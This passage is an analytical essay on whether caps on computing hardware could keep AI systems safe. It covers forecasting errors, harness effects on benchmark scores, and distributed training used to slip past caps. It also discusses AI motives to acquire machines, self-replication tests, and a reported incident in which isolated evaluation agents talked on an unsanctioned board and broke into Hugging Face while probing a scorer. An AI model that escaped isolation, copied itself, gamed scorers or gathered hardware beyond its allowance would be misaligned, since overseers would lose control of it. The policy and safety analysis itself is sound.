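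Schaeffer and colleagues replied in 2023 that many of the jumps came from the scoring. Suppose a model must get all ten digits of an answer right to score a point, and its errors are independent. At 50% accuracy per digit, it gets 0.1% of the answers right. At 80% it gets 11%, at 90% it gets 35%, and at 99% it gets 90%. The score jumps even though accuracy per digit improves steadily. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains that smoother measures, such as the probability a model gives to each correct token (a word or piece of a word), follow a predictable curve.

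This weakens the claim that the skills themselves appear suddenly, but it doesn't remove the danger. A ten-step break-in achieves little if any one step fails, so its success rate would rise just as steeply as the ten-digit score. A supervisor who measured each step separately would at least have some warning of the rise.

Others attribute the jumps to general improvement. *Large Language Models and Emergence* (2025) reports the view that larger models become predictably better at using examples in a prompt and following instructions, so they only seem to acquire particular skills suddenly.

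More recent work finds that some jumps are real but happen at unpredictable sizes. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained hundreds of small transformers to add numbers of up to 35 digits and tested them on 40 digits. Networks of the same size differed only in random choices such as their initial parameters. At many sizes, they split into one group that could add the longer numbers and another that mostly failed. The share that succeeded rose gradually with size. Someone who trained only one network at each size could still see a sudden jump when the first success followed a series of failures.

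Zhao and colleagues found a similar split in a language model of half a billion parameters. They made 80 copies of the model, replaced part of each with different random values, and trained each copy on a mixture of news and multiple-choice questions. With one mixture, some copies learned to answer in the required format and others never did. Nearly all the copies of a model three times as large learned it. The split remained when they used a continuous measure of error, so the scoring alone can't explain it.

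Testing a few models is an unreliable way to set a limit, because a dangerous skill may appear in only some training runs of the same size. If one run in 20 at a given size produces the skill, a laboratory that trains three models of that size has an 86% chance of not seeing it. If other people then train 100 more, the chance that at least one of those models has the skill is over 99%.

Zhao and colleagues also found a minimum depth, since networks with a single layer never learned to add the longer numbers, however wide they were. A safe hardware limit would need a minimum that holds for every possible program, but theirs holds for one task and one type of network.

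### More from a finished model

The forecasts discussed so far concern what training produces. A finished model can also do more without further training if it runs for longer or if somebody improves its harness. The clearest example is how GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model released in September 2026, performed on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar turn-based games. Players get no instructions and have to work out the rules and the goal, and people can solve all the games.

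ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports two best scores for the model, 62.7% and 99.9%, published on the same day. In the standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it selects. The other harness, the Provider Adapter, preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
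|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Very high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

In the standard harness, longer reasoning raised Astra's score from 17.5% at low effort to 62.7% at maximum, although Astra did better with no reasoning than with a little. Changing the harness helped far more. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Astra with no reasoning in the Provider Adapter beat Astra at maximum effort in the standard harness by 34 points.

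The better result didn't need more computing. On the games solved in both harnesses, the Provider Adapter runs used 49% fewer tokens and finished 3.66 times as fast. Five weeks earlier, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) described a similar effect in an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol. A supervisor who tested either model only in the standard harness would have greatly underestimated what it could do on the same hardware.

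Astra also surprised the test's designers, who had expected AI systems to keep needing more actions than people, even in games the systems could solve. In the Provider Adapter at maximum effort, Astra used fewer actions than the median successful player on 96% of levels. It invented a compact notation to track each game, and when ARC Prize let it run code, it wrote its own maze solvers and planners. People could know that the highest possible score was 100% without foreseeing the notation, but that bound didn't help predict how close Astra would come.

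Very small models can also gain from extra work on each problem. According to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), the main advance on earlier ARC puzzles was the refinement loop, in which a program repeatedly uses feedback to improve its attempt at one task. Some competitive entries used networks of 7 million parameters, or 28 megabytes at four bytes per parameter. These networks are specialists, so their results are weak evidence of how small a general researcher could be.

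A hardware limit is incomplete without a time limit, because a slower machine can make the same attempts if it has longer. Suppose a system has a 1% chance of solving a problem on each independent attempt and can check its answers. Its chance of success is 63% after 100 attempts and over 99% after 500, however long those attempts take. More time doesn't always help this much, because real attempts are rarely independent and some problems are beyond a given system however often it tries.

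The time limit also has to cover everything the system saves. If a supervisor stops the system after an hour but lets it reload its notes the next day, it can continue the same work. The Astra results show how much preserved reasoning can help.

### How well forecasters have done

Human forecasts have a mixed record, with some large errors in the direction the objection predicts. In a 2022 tournament, experts and superforecasters (people who had done exceptionally well in earlier forecasting contests) predicted AI results on three benchmarks and at the International Mathematical Olympiad. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*, superforecasters gave an average probability of 9.7% to the progress that occurred, and experts gave 24.6%. Superforecasters gave a 2.3% probability to gold-medal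 performance at the Olympiad by July 2025, and experts gave 8.6%.

They expected cheaper green hydrogen and much more capture of carbon dioxide from the air than the world achieved, so they were not pessimistic about technology in general.

Later surveys include both misses and good forecasts. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development* covers a survey of experts in late 2025, and its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* covers one in spring 2026. Epoch AI checked forecasts for the end of 2025 from 421 people, many of them junior AI professionals who expected fast progress.

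| What they forecast | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Hard programming problems (LiveCodeBench Pro) | 14% in 2026, 33% by the end of 2030 | 33% soon after the survey closed in December 2025 |
| Length of software task that an AI completes 80% of the time, end of 2026 | 3.4 hours | 3.1 hours by May 2026 |
| Cybersecurity contests (Cybench), end of 2025 | 62% | 82% |
| Simple computer tasks (OSWorld), end of 2025 | 60% | 72.6% |
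| Very hard mathematics (FrontierMath), end of 2025 | 40% | 40.7% |
| Bugs in real software (SWE-bench Verified), end of 2025 | 88% | 80.9% |

The first row is the largest miss, about five years, but the test had only 15 problems. GPT-5.2 solved five of them, but other models had probably already solved three of those, since GPT-5.2 added only two to the total, according to a note under the survey. The Cybench miss is more worrying for hardware limits, because an AI could escape a limit by breaking into other machines. The same forecasters gave only a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its rating of its models' chemical and biological risk to "high" that year, which it did.

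People who expect very fast progress also overestimate it. The AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* found that the length of the tasks AI could complete had grown 1.04 times as fast as the group's central model predicted, but only 0.66 times as fast as predicted by a graph the group had published by mistake.

Simple extrapolation has done well by comparison. In the 2022 tournament, individual forecasters did no better across all the subjects than an algorithm that continued existing trends. For AI, the best-known measure that combines scores from many benchmarks is the Epoch Capabilities Index. Epoch AI finds that the best score has risen steadily by 14 points a year since September 2024. Its trend line gave 165.3 for 3 September 2026, with a 90% interval of 162.0 to 170.8. GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI began releasing that day, scored 167. GPT-5 scored 150 in August 2025,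 so the rise between the two models was about 16 points a year.

GPT-5.6 Sol, released eight weeks before Astra, scored 7.8% on ARC-AGI-3 in the standard harness, against Astra's 62.7%. On the index, the gap between them was only six points. A forecaster could have predicted Astra's general level quite well and still been very surprised by its ARC-AGI-3 score.

The steady trend has also broken once, when reasoning models arrived. Before then, the index rose by about 6 points a year. Extending that line to September 2026 gives about 145, 22 points below Astra's score. The forecast that worked so well reached only three months beyond the last record-setting model in the data, so it did not test whether anyone can foresee the next break.

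None of these forecasts kept hardware fixed. Companies kept buying more computing power, so forecasters could misjudge their budgets, what they would get from each chip, or both. Comparing models of similar size gives a better idea of what one machine can run. LLaMA-33B, from February 2023, scores 107 on the index, and Gemma 4 31B, from April 2026, scores 142. That is a gain of more than 11 points a year with slightly fewer parameters, and the newer model is well above the 126 that GPT-4 scored in March 2023. Some of the gain may have come from more training compute.

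### How large a margin this record justifies

Past prediction errors can help estimate how far below a dangerous level a limit should be. One rough method is to convert each error into time and then into computing power, using the 3× and 6× yearly software gains that Ho and colleagues estimated. If a capability arrives two years earlier than predicted and software efficiency triples each year, the limit should have been nine times lower.

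| What the limit relies on | Past error | Margin at 3× a year | Margin at 6× a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| The index stays on its present trend | 5.5 points, the upper half of the 90% interval, or about 5 months | 1.5 times | 2 times |
| No new method breaks the trend | 22 points, or about 18 months | 5 times | 16 times |
| Experts can date a particular skill | About 5 years | 243 times | 7,776 times |

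The method probably overstates what software alone could do on a fixed machine, since part of the progress that surprised people came from larger budgets. But it leaves out gains from running systems for longer and from better harnesses, and forecasts could miss by more than the worst miss in a handful of surveys.

A 10- to 20-fold margin seems reasonable for a limit that only has to restrain general capability for a year or two before someone reviews it. The limit has to fall over time, because software that improves 3× a year uses up a 16-fold margin in two and a half years. Preventing one particular dangerous skill requires a margin in the hundreds or thousands.

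A margin also has to be applied to a starting estimate, and Byrnes's estimate of 10<sup>14</sup> FLOP/s is only an upper bound on the smallest dangerous machine. Dividing it by 7,776 gives about 1.3 × 10<sup>10</sup> FLOP/s, roughly the speed of the Raspberry Pi in Cogliati's list. That computer is far slower than a current phone, and Cogliati could not say whether it was safe.

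## Whether a hardware limit stays in force

A limit of 1.3 × 10<sup>10</sup> FLOP/s, or any other figure, no longer constrains the system once it runs on a bigger machine. The AI might obtain more computing power itself, its owners might add some, or a government might fail to enforce the rule. How likely each is depends on what the system or the people around it would gain, and on whether anyone would notice.

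### Reasons for an AI to seek more hardware

In *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro argued that almost any goal gives a capable AI a reason to acquire resources, even if nobody programs it to want them. A chess program with more computers can examine more positions and win more games, so if it can also plan in the wider world, it has a reason to get more computers. The same holds for an AI that proves theorems or runs a factory.

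Even an AI with a modest goal can have a reason to acquire more resources. In *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve*, the law professor Salib (2024) gives the example of an AI told to clean the dust from exactly one room. It might use a large share of the world's resources to check repeatedly that it had missed nothing.

Other considerations can outweigh this reason, above all the risk of getting caught. Suppose a system has a 50% chance of reaching its goal on its present machine and would have a 90% chance with ten machines. If supervisors catch it trying to get them, they switch it off. The system then has a better chance of reaching its goal by trying if the chance of detection is below about 44%, since 0.56 × 0.9 is about 0.5. Supervision can therefore deter such a system, but only if it catches attempts fairly often and the system knows that it does.

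Salib argues that one way for an AI to gain capability, improving itself, may look too dangerous to the AI. He applies the usual worry about advanced AI to the AI's own position:

1. A more capable successor with different goals would compete with the original for resources and might disable it.
2. The original can't easily pass on its goals. Training rewards behaviour, and a system may learn a goal that merely accompanied the reward. Salib cites an AI that earned rewards for opening chests, in a training world where keys were always scarcer than chests. In a world with twice as many keys as chests, it went on collecting every key.
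3. An AI's learned goals are spread across billions of parameters that nobody can yet interpret. It would face the same alignment problem (giving a system the goals its maker intends) as human developers do.
4. Understanding this danger is easier than doing original AI research, which is easier than solving alignment. An AI that could improve itself would therefore probably already see the risk, and would wait until it had solved alignment.

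He predicts that progress will level off for a time at roughly human ability, at least if the AIs have any say in it.

Salib's argument does little to support the hardware proposal because he treats better hardware as close to an exception. An AI that runs the same parameters on a faster machine keeps roughly the same goals, and he calls this a "relatively limited and low-risk kind of self-improvement". He cautions that running much faster might change the AI's priorities, and that a project such as building a chip factory involves so many visible steps that people would have a good chance of discovering it. Renting existing computers takes far fewer steps. An AI that, for Salib's reasons, refused to retrain itself could still have Omohundro's reason to seek more machines, which a hardware limit has to stop it from getting.

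He is more doubtful that an AI would copy itself. If its goal refers to itself, such as maximising the amount of metal it bends itself, each copy is a new competitor.

The self-improvement experiments show no sign of the reluctance Salib expects. The Darwin Gödel Machine's agents rewrote their own code round after round because the researchers' program instructed them to. Salib's argument is about far-sighted planners, which these agents are not. He sets aside tools that people use to improve AI and that have no awareness of their own goals, though he calls them a serious danger. But an owner who wants faster progress can choose such a tool.

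### What agents have managed so far

An agent that reads a file on an outside server has left its test environment, but that doesn't let it think faster or longer. To get past a hardware limit, it has to run its own computations on another machine and keep them running.

In 2025 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, published RepliBench, a set of tests of the skills an AI would need to copy itself without permission. These skills include obtaining resources, getting hold of a model's parameters, installing a copy elsewhere and keeping it running. Given ten attempts at a task, the best model in the study, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a better than even chance of success in 15 of the 20 groups of tasks, and in 9 of the 20 on the hardest versions. The models could start machines at cloud companies, but they struggled with identity checks and with setting up copies that would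 last.

The institute concluded that those models posed no credible threat of self-replication, though they were improving quickly. Newer models probably do better. The tests suggest that cloud companies can make it much harder for a model to rent hardware by checking who their customers are. The tests measure how well models perform when instructed, and don't show that a model would try this unprompted.

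In July 2026, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR investigated and reported that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unsanctioned board, and that about 700 joined the attack. It judged that they were mainly trying to understand how the evaluation's scorer worked.

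The incident is a serious warning for anyone who relies on isolation to enforce a hardware limit, because the agents reached computers that nobody had given them. It is much weaker evidence that agents will gather processors. In METR's account, the agents were seeking information, and breaking into a server doesn't provide the specialised chips and large memory that a big model needs.

Starting with a small model makes a hardware limit harder to enforce, because the model needs much less hardware and a supervisor would have to keep it away from more machines. A system that needs a rack of data-centre chips can move to relatively few places, while one that fits on a gaming card could run on millions of privately owned computers.

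### Joining permitted machines

People can exceed a hardware limit without breaking into anything, and the owner of a system held back by the limit has a motive to do so. If the rule caps each machine, the owner can connect several.

In *Thoughts on Hardware limits to Prevent AGI?*, Cogliati argues that the legal limit must be well below the highest level people believe to be safe, because someone could join many computers together. How far below depends on how many they could join, and he suspects the limit must be at least a thousand times lower.

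Even that margin may be too small for the machines he lists. A limit at a thousandth of the speed of Watson, which he thinks is probably dangerous, would still permit the Raspberry Pi, and about 5,900 of those match Watson's speed on paper. The margin for clusters also comes on top of the margin for bad forecasts, and dividing 1.3 × 10<sup>10</sup> FLOP/s by another thousand gives 1.3 × 10<sup>7</sup>, about a twelfth of the speed of a Cray-1.

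Enforcing such a limit would mean removing most of the world's existing computers. Cogliati expects this to be hard and thinks it might create a black market. Banning only graphics processors would not be enough, because people can also build clusters from ordinary processors. He estimates that manufacturers could make a desktop computer as fast as a Cray-1 using 1990s technology, with chip features 0.35 micrometres wide.

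How much an owner gains from joining machines depends on the work. Computers that run separate copies of a finished model hardly need to communicate. Splitting the training of a single model across machines is harder because they have to keep combining their results, so developers normally place them side by side with very fast connections. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) distinguishes two ways to train a model without keeping all the machines at one site. In distributed training, one organisation coordinates computers in several distant places, as OpenAI did for GPT-4.5. In decentralised training, many contributors supply computers and no central body coordinates them, as with the model INTELLECT-1.

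Newer methods let each site work alone for longer before it exchanges results. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) cites startups that trained models of up to 10 billion parameters across continents, and research in which large-scale training needed a hundredth of the usual bandwidth between machines. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026) lists a later project, Covenant-72B, in which participants who did not have to trust one another trained a 72-billion-parameter language model over the internet.

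*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) compares using many small clusters to evade a limit with splitting a large financial transaction into small ones to avoid reporting it. According to the paper, a determined government would probably accept the loss of efficiency. If dividing a training run among 20 data centres raised its cost by 30%, a state that wanted to break an agreement could easily pay.

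*The Closing Window* (2026) discusses several responses. Regulators could cap the memory of unmonitored clusters or reduce the permitted size of a cluster, which would make tracking harder and more intrusive. Internet providers could watch for the traffic patterns of a shared training run, though a skilled adversary might disguise them. Intelligence agencies could look for such projects directly.

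The memory cap is promising because many of these methods keep a whole copy of the model at each site. Training commonly takes about 16 bytes of memory per parameter, so a site with 1,280 gigabytes can train a model of at most about 80 billion parameters, however many other sites take part. Splitting one copy across several sites avoids this limit, but the sites then have to communicate much more.

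Mueller, a critic cited in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, says that AI computing is "just distributed computing", so governing it would require total control of the world's networked computers. He considers that unrealistic at best. The paper calls his view the strongest sceptical position. It warns that if distributed training keeps scaling up, the physical signs of a large training run could fade within a decade.

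### The lines that rules draw

The best-known computing threshold in existing law triggers duties for developers but doesn't cap the computing they may use. Under Article 51 of the European Union's AI Act, regulators presume that a general-purpose model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP. The developer must then notify the European Commission, and may argue that the model poses no systemic risk. If that argument fails, Article 55 requires the developer to test the model, assess and reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect it against theft. A developer that does all this may train with ten or a hundred times as much computing. The Commission can change the threshold as algorithms and hardware improve.

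Actual caps exist only as proposals. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) sets out a draft treaty for a worldwide moratorium on dangerous AI development. The most detailed proposal is MIRI's *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), which sets out a full agreement for a coalition led by the United States and China.

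Their draft limits both training and the ownership of chips. Anyone with a cluster larger than 16 H100s or the equivalent, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to place it in a declared facility, where inspectors could check its use. The table shows how long 16 H100s would take to reach each training threshold, using 8-bit numbers and half of their rated speed, as Scher and colleagues assume.

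| Computing used in training | What the rule requires above this line | Time on 16 H100s |
|---|---|---|
| 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP (MIRI) | Approval by inspectors, who may monitor the run | 7 days |
| 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP of further training on an existing model (MIRI) | Prohibited | 73 days |
| 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP (MIRI) | Prohibited | 2 years |
| 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP (EU) | Extra duties for the developer | 20 years |

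DeepSeek-V3 took about 3 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, so the prohibition would cover models that developers have already built. Scher and colleagues set the threshold there because nobody can say how much training is dangerous, and because they expect software to improve. They set a lower threshold for further training because many capable models are already public. Governments can't recall those models, but they could stop anyone from changing them greatly.

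The draft sets the ownership threshold at 15,824 teraFLOP/s, a little below the figure Cogliati quotes. Hardware above the threshold would remain legal but would need monitoring. A cluster would also exceed the threshold if it had more than 1,280 gigabytes of memory, the amount in 16 H100s. The draft measures speed in 16-bit operations. At that precision, an RTX 4090 can reach about 330 teraFLOP/s in the matrix calculations that AI uses, four times its rated speed for 32-bit numbers. About 48 of the cards in one room would therefore exceed the threshold for speed, and 54 would exceed the one for memory.

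Scher and colleagues set the limit at 16 chips partly because few private individuals own that many, and partly because smaller clusters are hard to find. They think inspectors could easily find data centres with 100,000 chips and probably those with 10,000. They are unsure about those with 1,000 and expect real difficulty below 100, a range that includes their own limit.

If 20 owners of permitted 16-chip clusters trained one model together and lost 30% of their computing power to poor connections, they could reach the prohibited 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP in about seven weeks. The draft forbids this because it counts chips that work together over a network as one cluster, but the rule only works if someone notices the joint training.

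The training limits also barely affect the small self-improving system that the hardware proposal began with. Even at its 16-bit speed, one RTX 4090 needs almost a year to reach 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP, the lowest threshold. In that time, a system could rewrite its harness and retrain small parts of itself hundreds of times without anyone's approval. The draft mainly prevents people from training powerful new models, and leaves them free to run existing ones.

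Scher and colleagues defend this by saying that, as of August 2025, existing models did not obviously seem able to bring superintelligence much closer just by running. That judgement is becoming outdated, because Shi and colleagues' agents have since carried out four rounds of post-training without human intervention. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that once a model can automate much of AI research, governments would have to control how people run models as well as how they train them. Such controls would be more invasive, because it is harder for inspectors to tell that an existing model is doing dangerous work than that someone is creating a new one.

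### Why MIRI would restrict research as well

A limit on training computation weakens as software improves. Barnett's count suggests that about half of the recent innovations he studied could have been developed on eight H100s. Scher and colleagues therefore propose banning some AI research, though they admit this is "normally a bad idea".

The first is steady progress. Scher and colleagues use an estimate that the computing needed for a given capability falls threefold a year, so the smallest cluster that inspectors must monitor shrinks at the same rate. A limit that starts at 16 H100s would have to drop below one H100 after three years and below one RTX 4090 after four. Governments would then have to monitor ordinary home computers, which Scher and colleagues doubt is possible and consider morally undesirable in any case. Patel and Han measured a slower rate of 1.57× a year on a fixed budget,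 and at that rate the limit would still be 1.7 H100s after five years.

Progress can also come in jumps. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer alone cut the computing needed by a factor of 7.2, equal to about two years of normal progress. Inspectors have time to lower the limit when progress is steady, but a jump may leave them none. Scher and colleagues also say that an approach to AI other than deep learning might need far less computing from the start.

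The ban would cover better methods for training general-purpose systems, methods for training outside monitored facilities, and more efficient AI chips. Researchers could still build AI for particular purposes such as medical diagnosis. By the draft's estimate, only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to do the forbidden work, so governments could use interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence gathering to check on them. Larger permitted training runs could use only methods on an approved list. If inspectors found an unfamiliar method in the code, they would have evidence that someone had done forbidden research.

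They cite as a precedent the US Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which restricts certain information about nuclear weapons from the moment anyone creates it. Nuclear secrecy had the advantage that a bomb also needs rare materials, whereas an idea for training a model more efficiently needs only computers that the agreement would let people keep.

The checks also assume that people do the research. A system that improves itself on a permitted machine can't be interviewed and has no colleagues to report it. Its owner may know what it is doing, but an owner who profits from the work has little reason to disclose it. The research ban closes the gap in the hardware limits only while AI research still requires human experts.

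### How growing computing power weakens an agreement

An agreement can also weaken even while everyone obeys it. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, Gan (2026) models two countries that pause AI development together and asks how much time each would have to respond if the other secretly resumed.

One country leads and the other is six months behind. Capability runs from 0, for a model that automates machine learning engineering, to 1, for a model that surpasses human scientists in every field. If *F* is the leader's capability and *F*<sub>B</sub> the follower's, the follower advances at a rate of

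its own research + *δ*(*F* − *F*<sub>B</sub>).

The second term represents ideas that spread from the leader to the follower. These ideas close 10.6% of the gap each month and at first account for 81% of the follower's progress. If the leader stops, their contribution shrinks as the gap narrows, so the follower takes 12 months to catch up instead of six.

During the joint pause, both countries stop capability research, so the gap between them stays the same. Their stock of computing power keeps doubling every six months. Gan assumes that research speed grows with the square root of computing power, so research speed doubles every year. A follower that starts cheating later in the pause has more computing power to close the same gap.

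| Months into the pause | Time a cheating follower needs to catch up | Monitoring needed to deter it |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 months | 0.032 |
| 12 | 8.6 months | 0.045 |
| 18 | 7.1 months | 0.054 |
| 24 | 5.7 months | 0.067 |

The last column follows from a calculation about incentives. Let *m* be the rate at which inspectors would discover cheating, in findings per month, and *w* the number of months before discovery comes too late. The chance of discovery in time is 1 − e<sup>−*mw*</sup>. Gan gives each country a payoff of 2.5 if both keep the pause, 3.2 if it cheats and gets away with it, and 1.0 if both race openly, which is what happens after discovery. Cheating doesn't pay if

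3.2 × e<sup>−*mw*</sup> + 1.0 × (1 − e<sup>−*mw*</sup>) ≤ 2.5,

which requires *mw* to be at least 0.383.

Monitoring also lowers each country's payoff by 27*m*. The pause is worth only 1.5 more than an open race, so neither country will accept monitoring above 1.5/27, or 0.056 findings a month. Dividing 0.383 by 0.056 gives the shortest workable window, about 6.9 months. The follower's catch-up time falls below this after 18.9 months. From then on, the countries could still deter cheating, but the monitoring needed would lower their payoffs by more than the pause adds.

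Changing the assumptions moves the date a great deal:

- With monitoring at half the cost, the agreement remains workable until month 31.8. At double the cost, it can't start.
- If a country needs two months to restart its own programme after discovering cheating, the date falls to month 10.9.
- If computing power doubles every three months instead of every six, the date is also month 10.9.
- If the agreement also commits the follower to match the leader's safety research, the date moves out to month 25.5.

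Rivals have less time for an agreement when they are more equal. A follower that is six months behind but has as much computing power as the leader catches up in 4.4 months, which is too fast for an agreement at the baseline cost of monitoring. Gan applies the model to an AI Futures Project plan for a five-year pause, which is far longer than the baseline allows.

The direction of this result is more reliable than the dates. If two countries freeze their capabilities but keep adding computers, either one can break out faster later. The dates depend on payoffs that Gan chose for illustration and says no evidence can determine. When he replaces the assumed risks with the higher ones from the scenario behind the model, the agreement works only between months 6.1 and 10.4.

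The model also assumes that overtaking a paused rival is decisive in itself. In the baseline, a follower that cheats from the first day overtakes the waiting leader, but the leader still reaches the top of the scale first after restarting on schedule. The leader's lost time matters only if the follower can use its temporary lead. The minimum level of monitoring makes cheating unprofitable only on average, and a country that cheated anyway would have a 68% chance of escaping discovery until it was too late.

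A strict hardware limit would remove the cause of the shrinking window. If neither country added computing power, a cheating follower would need the same time to catch up at any point in the pause, unless it found better software. Scher and colleagues chose a looser limit in their draft, which allows chip production to continue under supervision because the chips are useful for permitted work. They note that if governments dismantled the chips and the factories, a country that broke the agreement might need a decade or more to rebuild them.

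### Whether a limit could exclude only the ethical systems

In *The Fatal AGI Hardware Gap*, Cogliati questions the assumption made so far that a lower hardware limit is safer if someone can enforce it. Let *A* be the least hardware that can run any AGI, and *E* the least that can run an ethical one, meaning one that can correctly choose actions that don't harm other beings. *E* can't be smaller than *A*, because an ethical AGI is still an AGI. Cogliati thinks *E* is probably larger, because a programmer could take the smallest ethical AGI, delete the part that works out which atoms other beings are using, and have a smaller system that takes whatever atoms it can.

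A limit between *A* and *E* would then permit only dangerous AGIs. Governments could cause this by lowering a limit from above *E* into this gap, and nobody could tell that it had happened, because nobody knows where *A* or *E* lies. Cogliati allows that the gap may not exist, either because AGIs work out ethics more or less automatically or because ethics is easy to add.

One commenter objected that a limit high enough to permit a superintelligence is fatal whether it is above or below *E*. Cogliati answered that this is right only if a superintelligence created at random is almost certain to be unethical. If people had, say, a 10% chance of surviving it, a limit that excluded the ethical systems would remove that chance. The reply was that the odds for a system drawn at random are infinitesimal, in which case such a limit loses nothing. Another objection was that *E* falls over time. On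 this view, MIRI regards *E* as infinite now because nobody can build an ethical AGI on any hardware, but research on how models work internally might lower it to perhaps twice *A*. Cogliati replied that by *E* he meant the minimum for any possible technology, which doesn't change. He agreed that the situation would be quite different once people knew how to build an ethical AGI.

The commenter's version of *E* is more useful to a regulator, because the regulator's concern is how much hardware developers would need for an ethical system while the limit is in force. A limit can reduce that amount by giving researchers more time.

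The argument also uses the wrong probability. Cogliati's 10% is the chance that an AGI is ethical if someone builds one, and he notes that more computing power makes it more likely that someone will. Suppose that under a high limit there is an 80% chance that someone builds an AGI and a 90% chance that it is dangerous, so the total risk is 72%. Under a lower limit inside the gap, any AGI would be dangerous, but if the chance that someone builds one falls to 50%, so does the total risk. With these figures, lowering the limit increases the total risk only if the chance that someone builds an AGI stays above 72%. A small cut that hardly slows development could therefore increase the risk, but a large one probably would not.

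Ethical behavior also may not require much hardware. A system could avoid much harm by declining any action whose effects it can't assess, and the main drawback would be lost usefulness rather than extra memory use. A tight limit is more likely to compromise supervision. If a second model has to monitor the first on the same capped machine, it takes up capacity the owner could use for other work, so the owner has a motive to switch the monitor off. Regulators could reduce that motive by exempting monitoring from the cap, provided they could stop owners from using the extra capacity for anything else.
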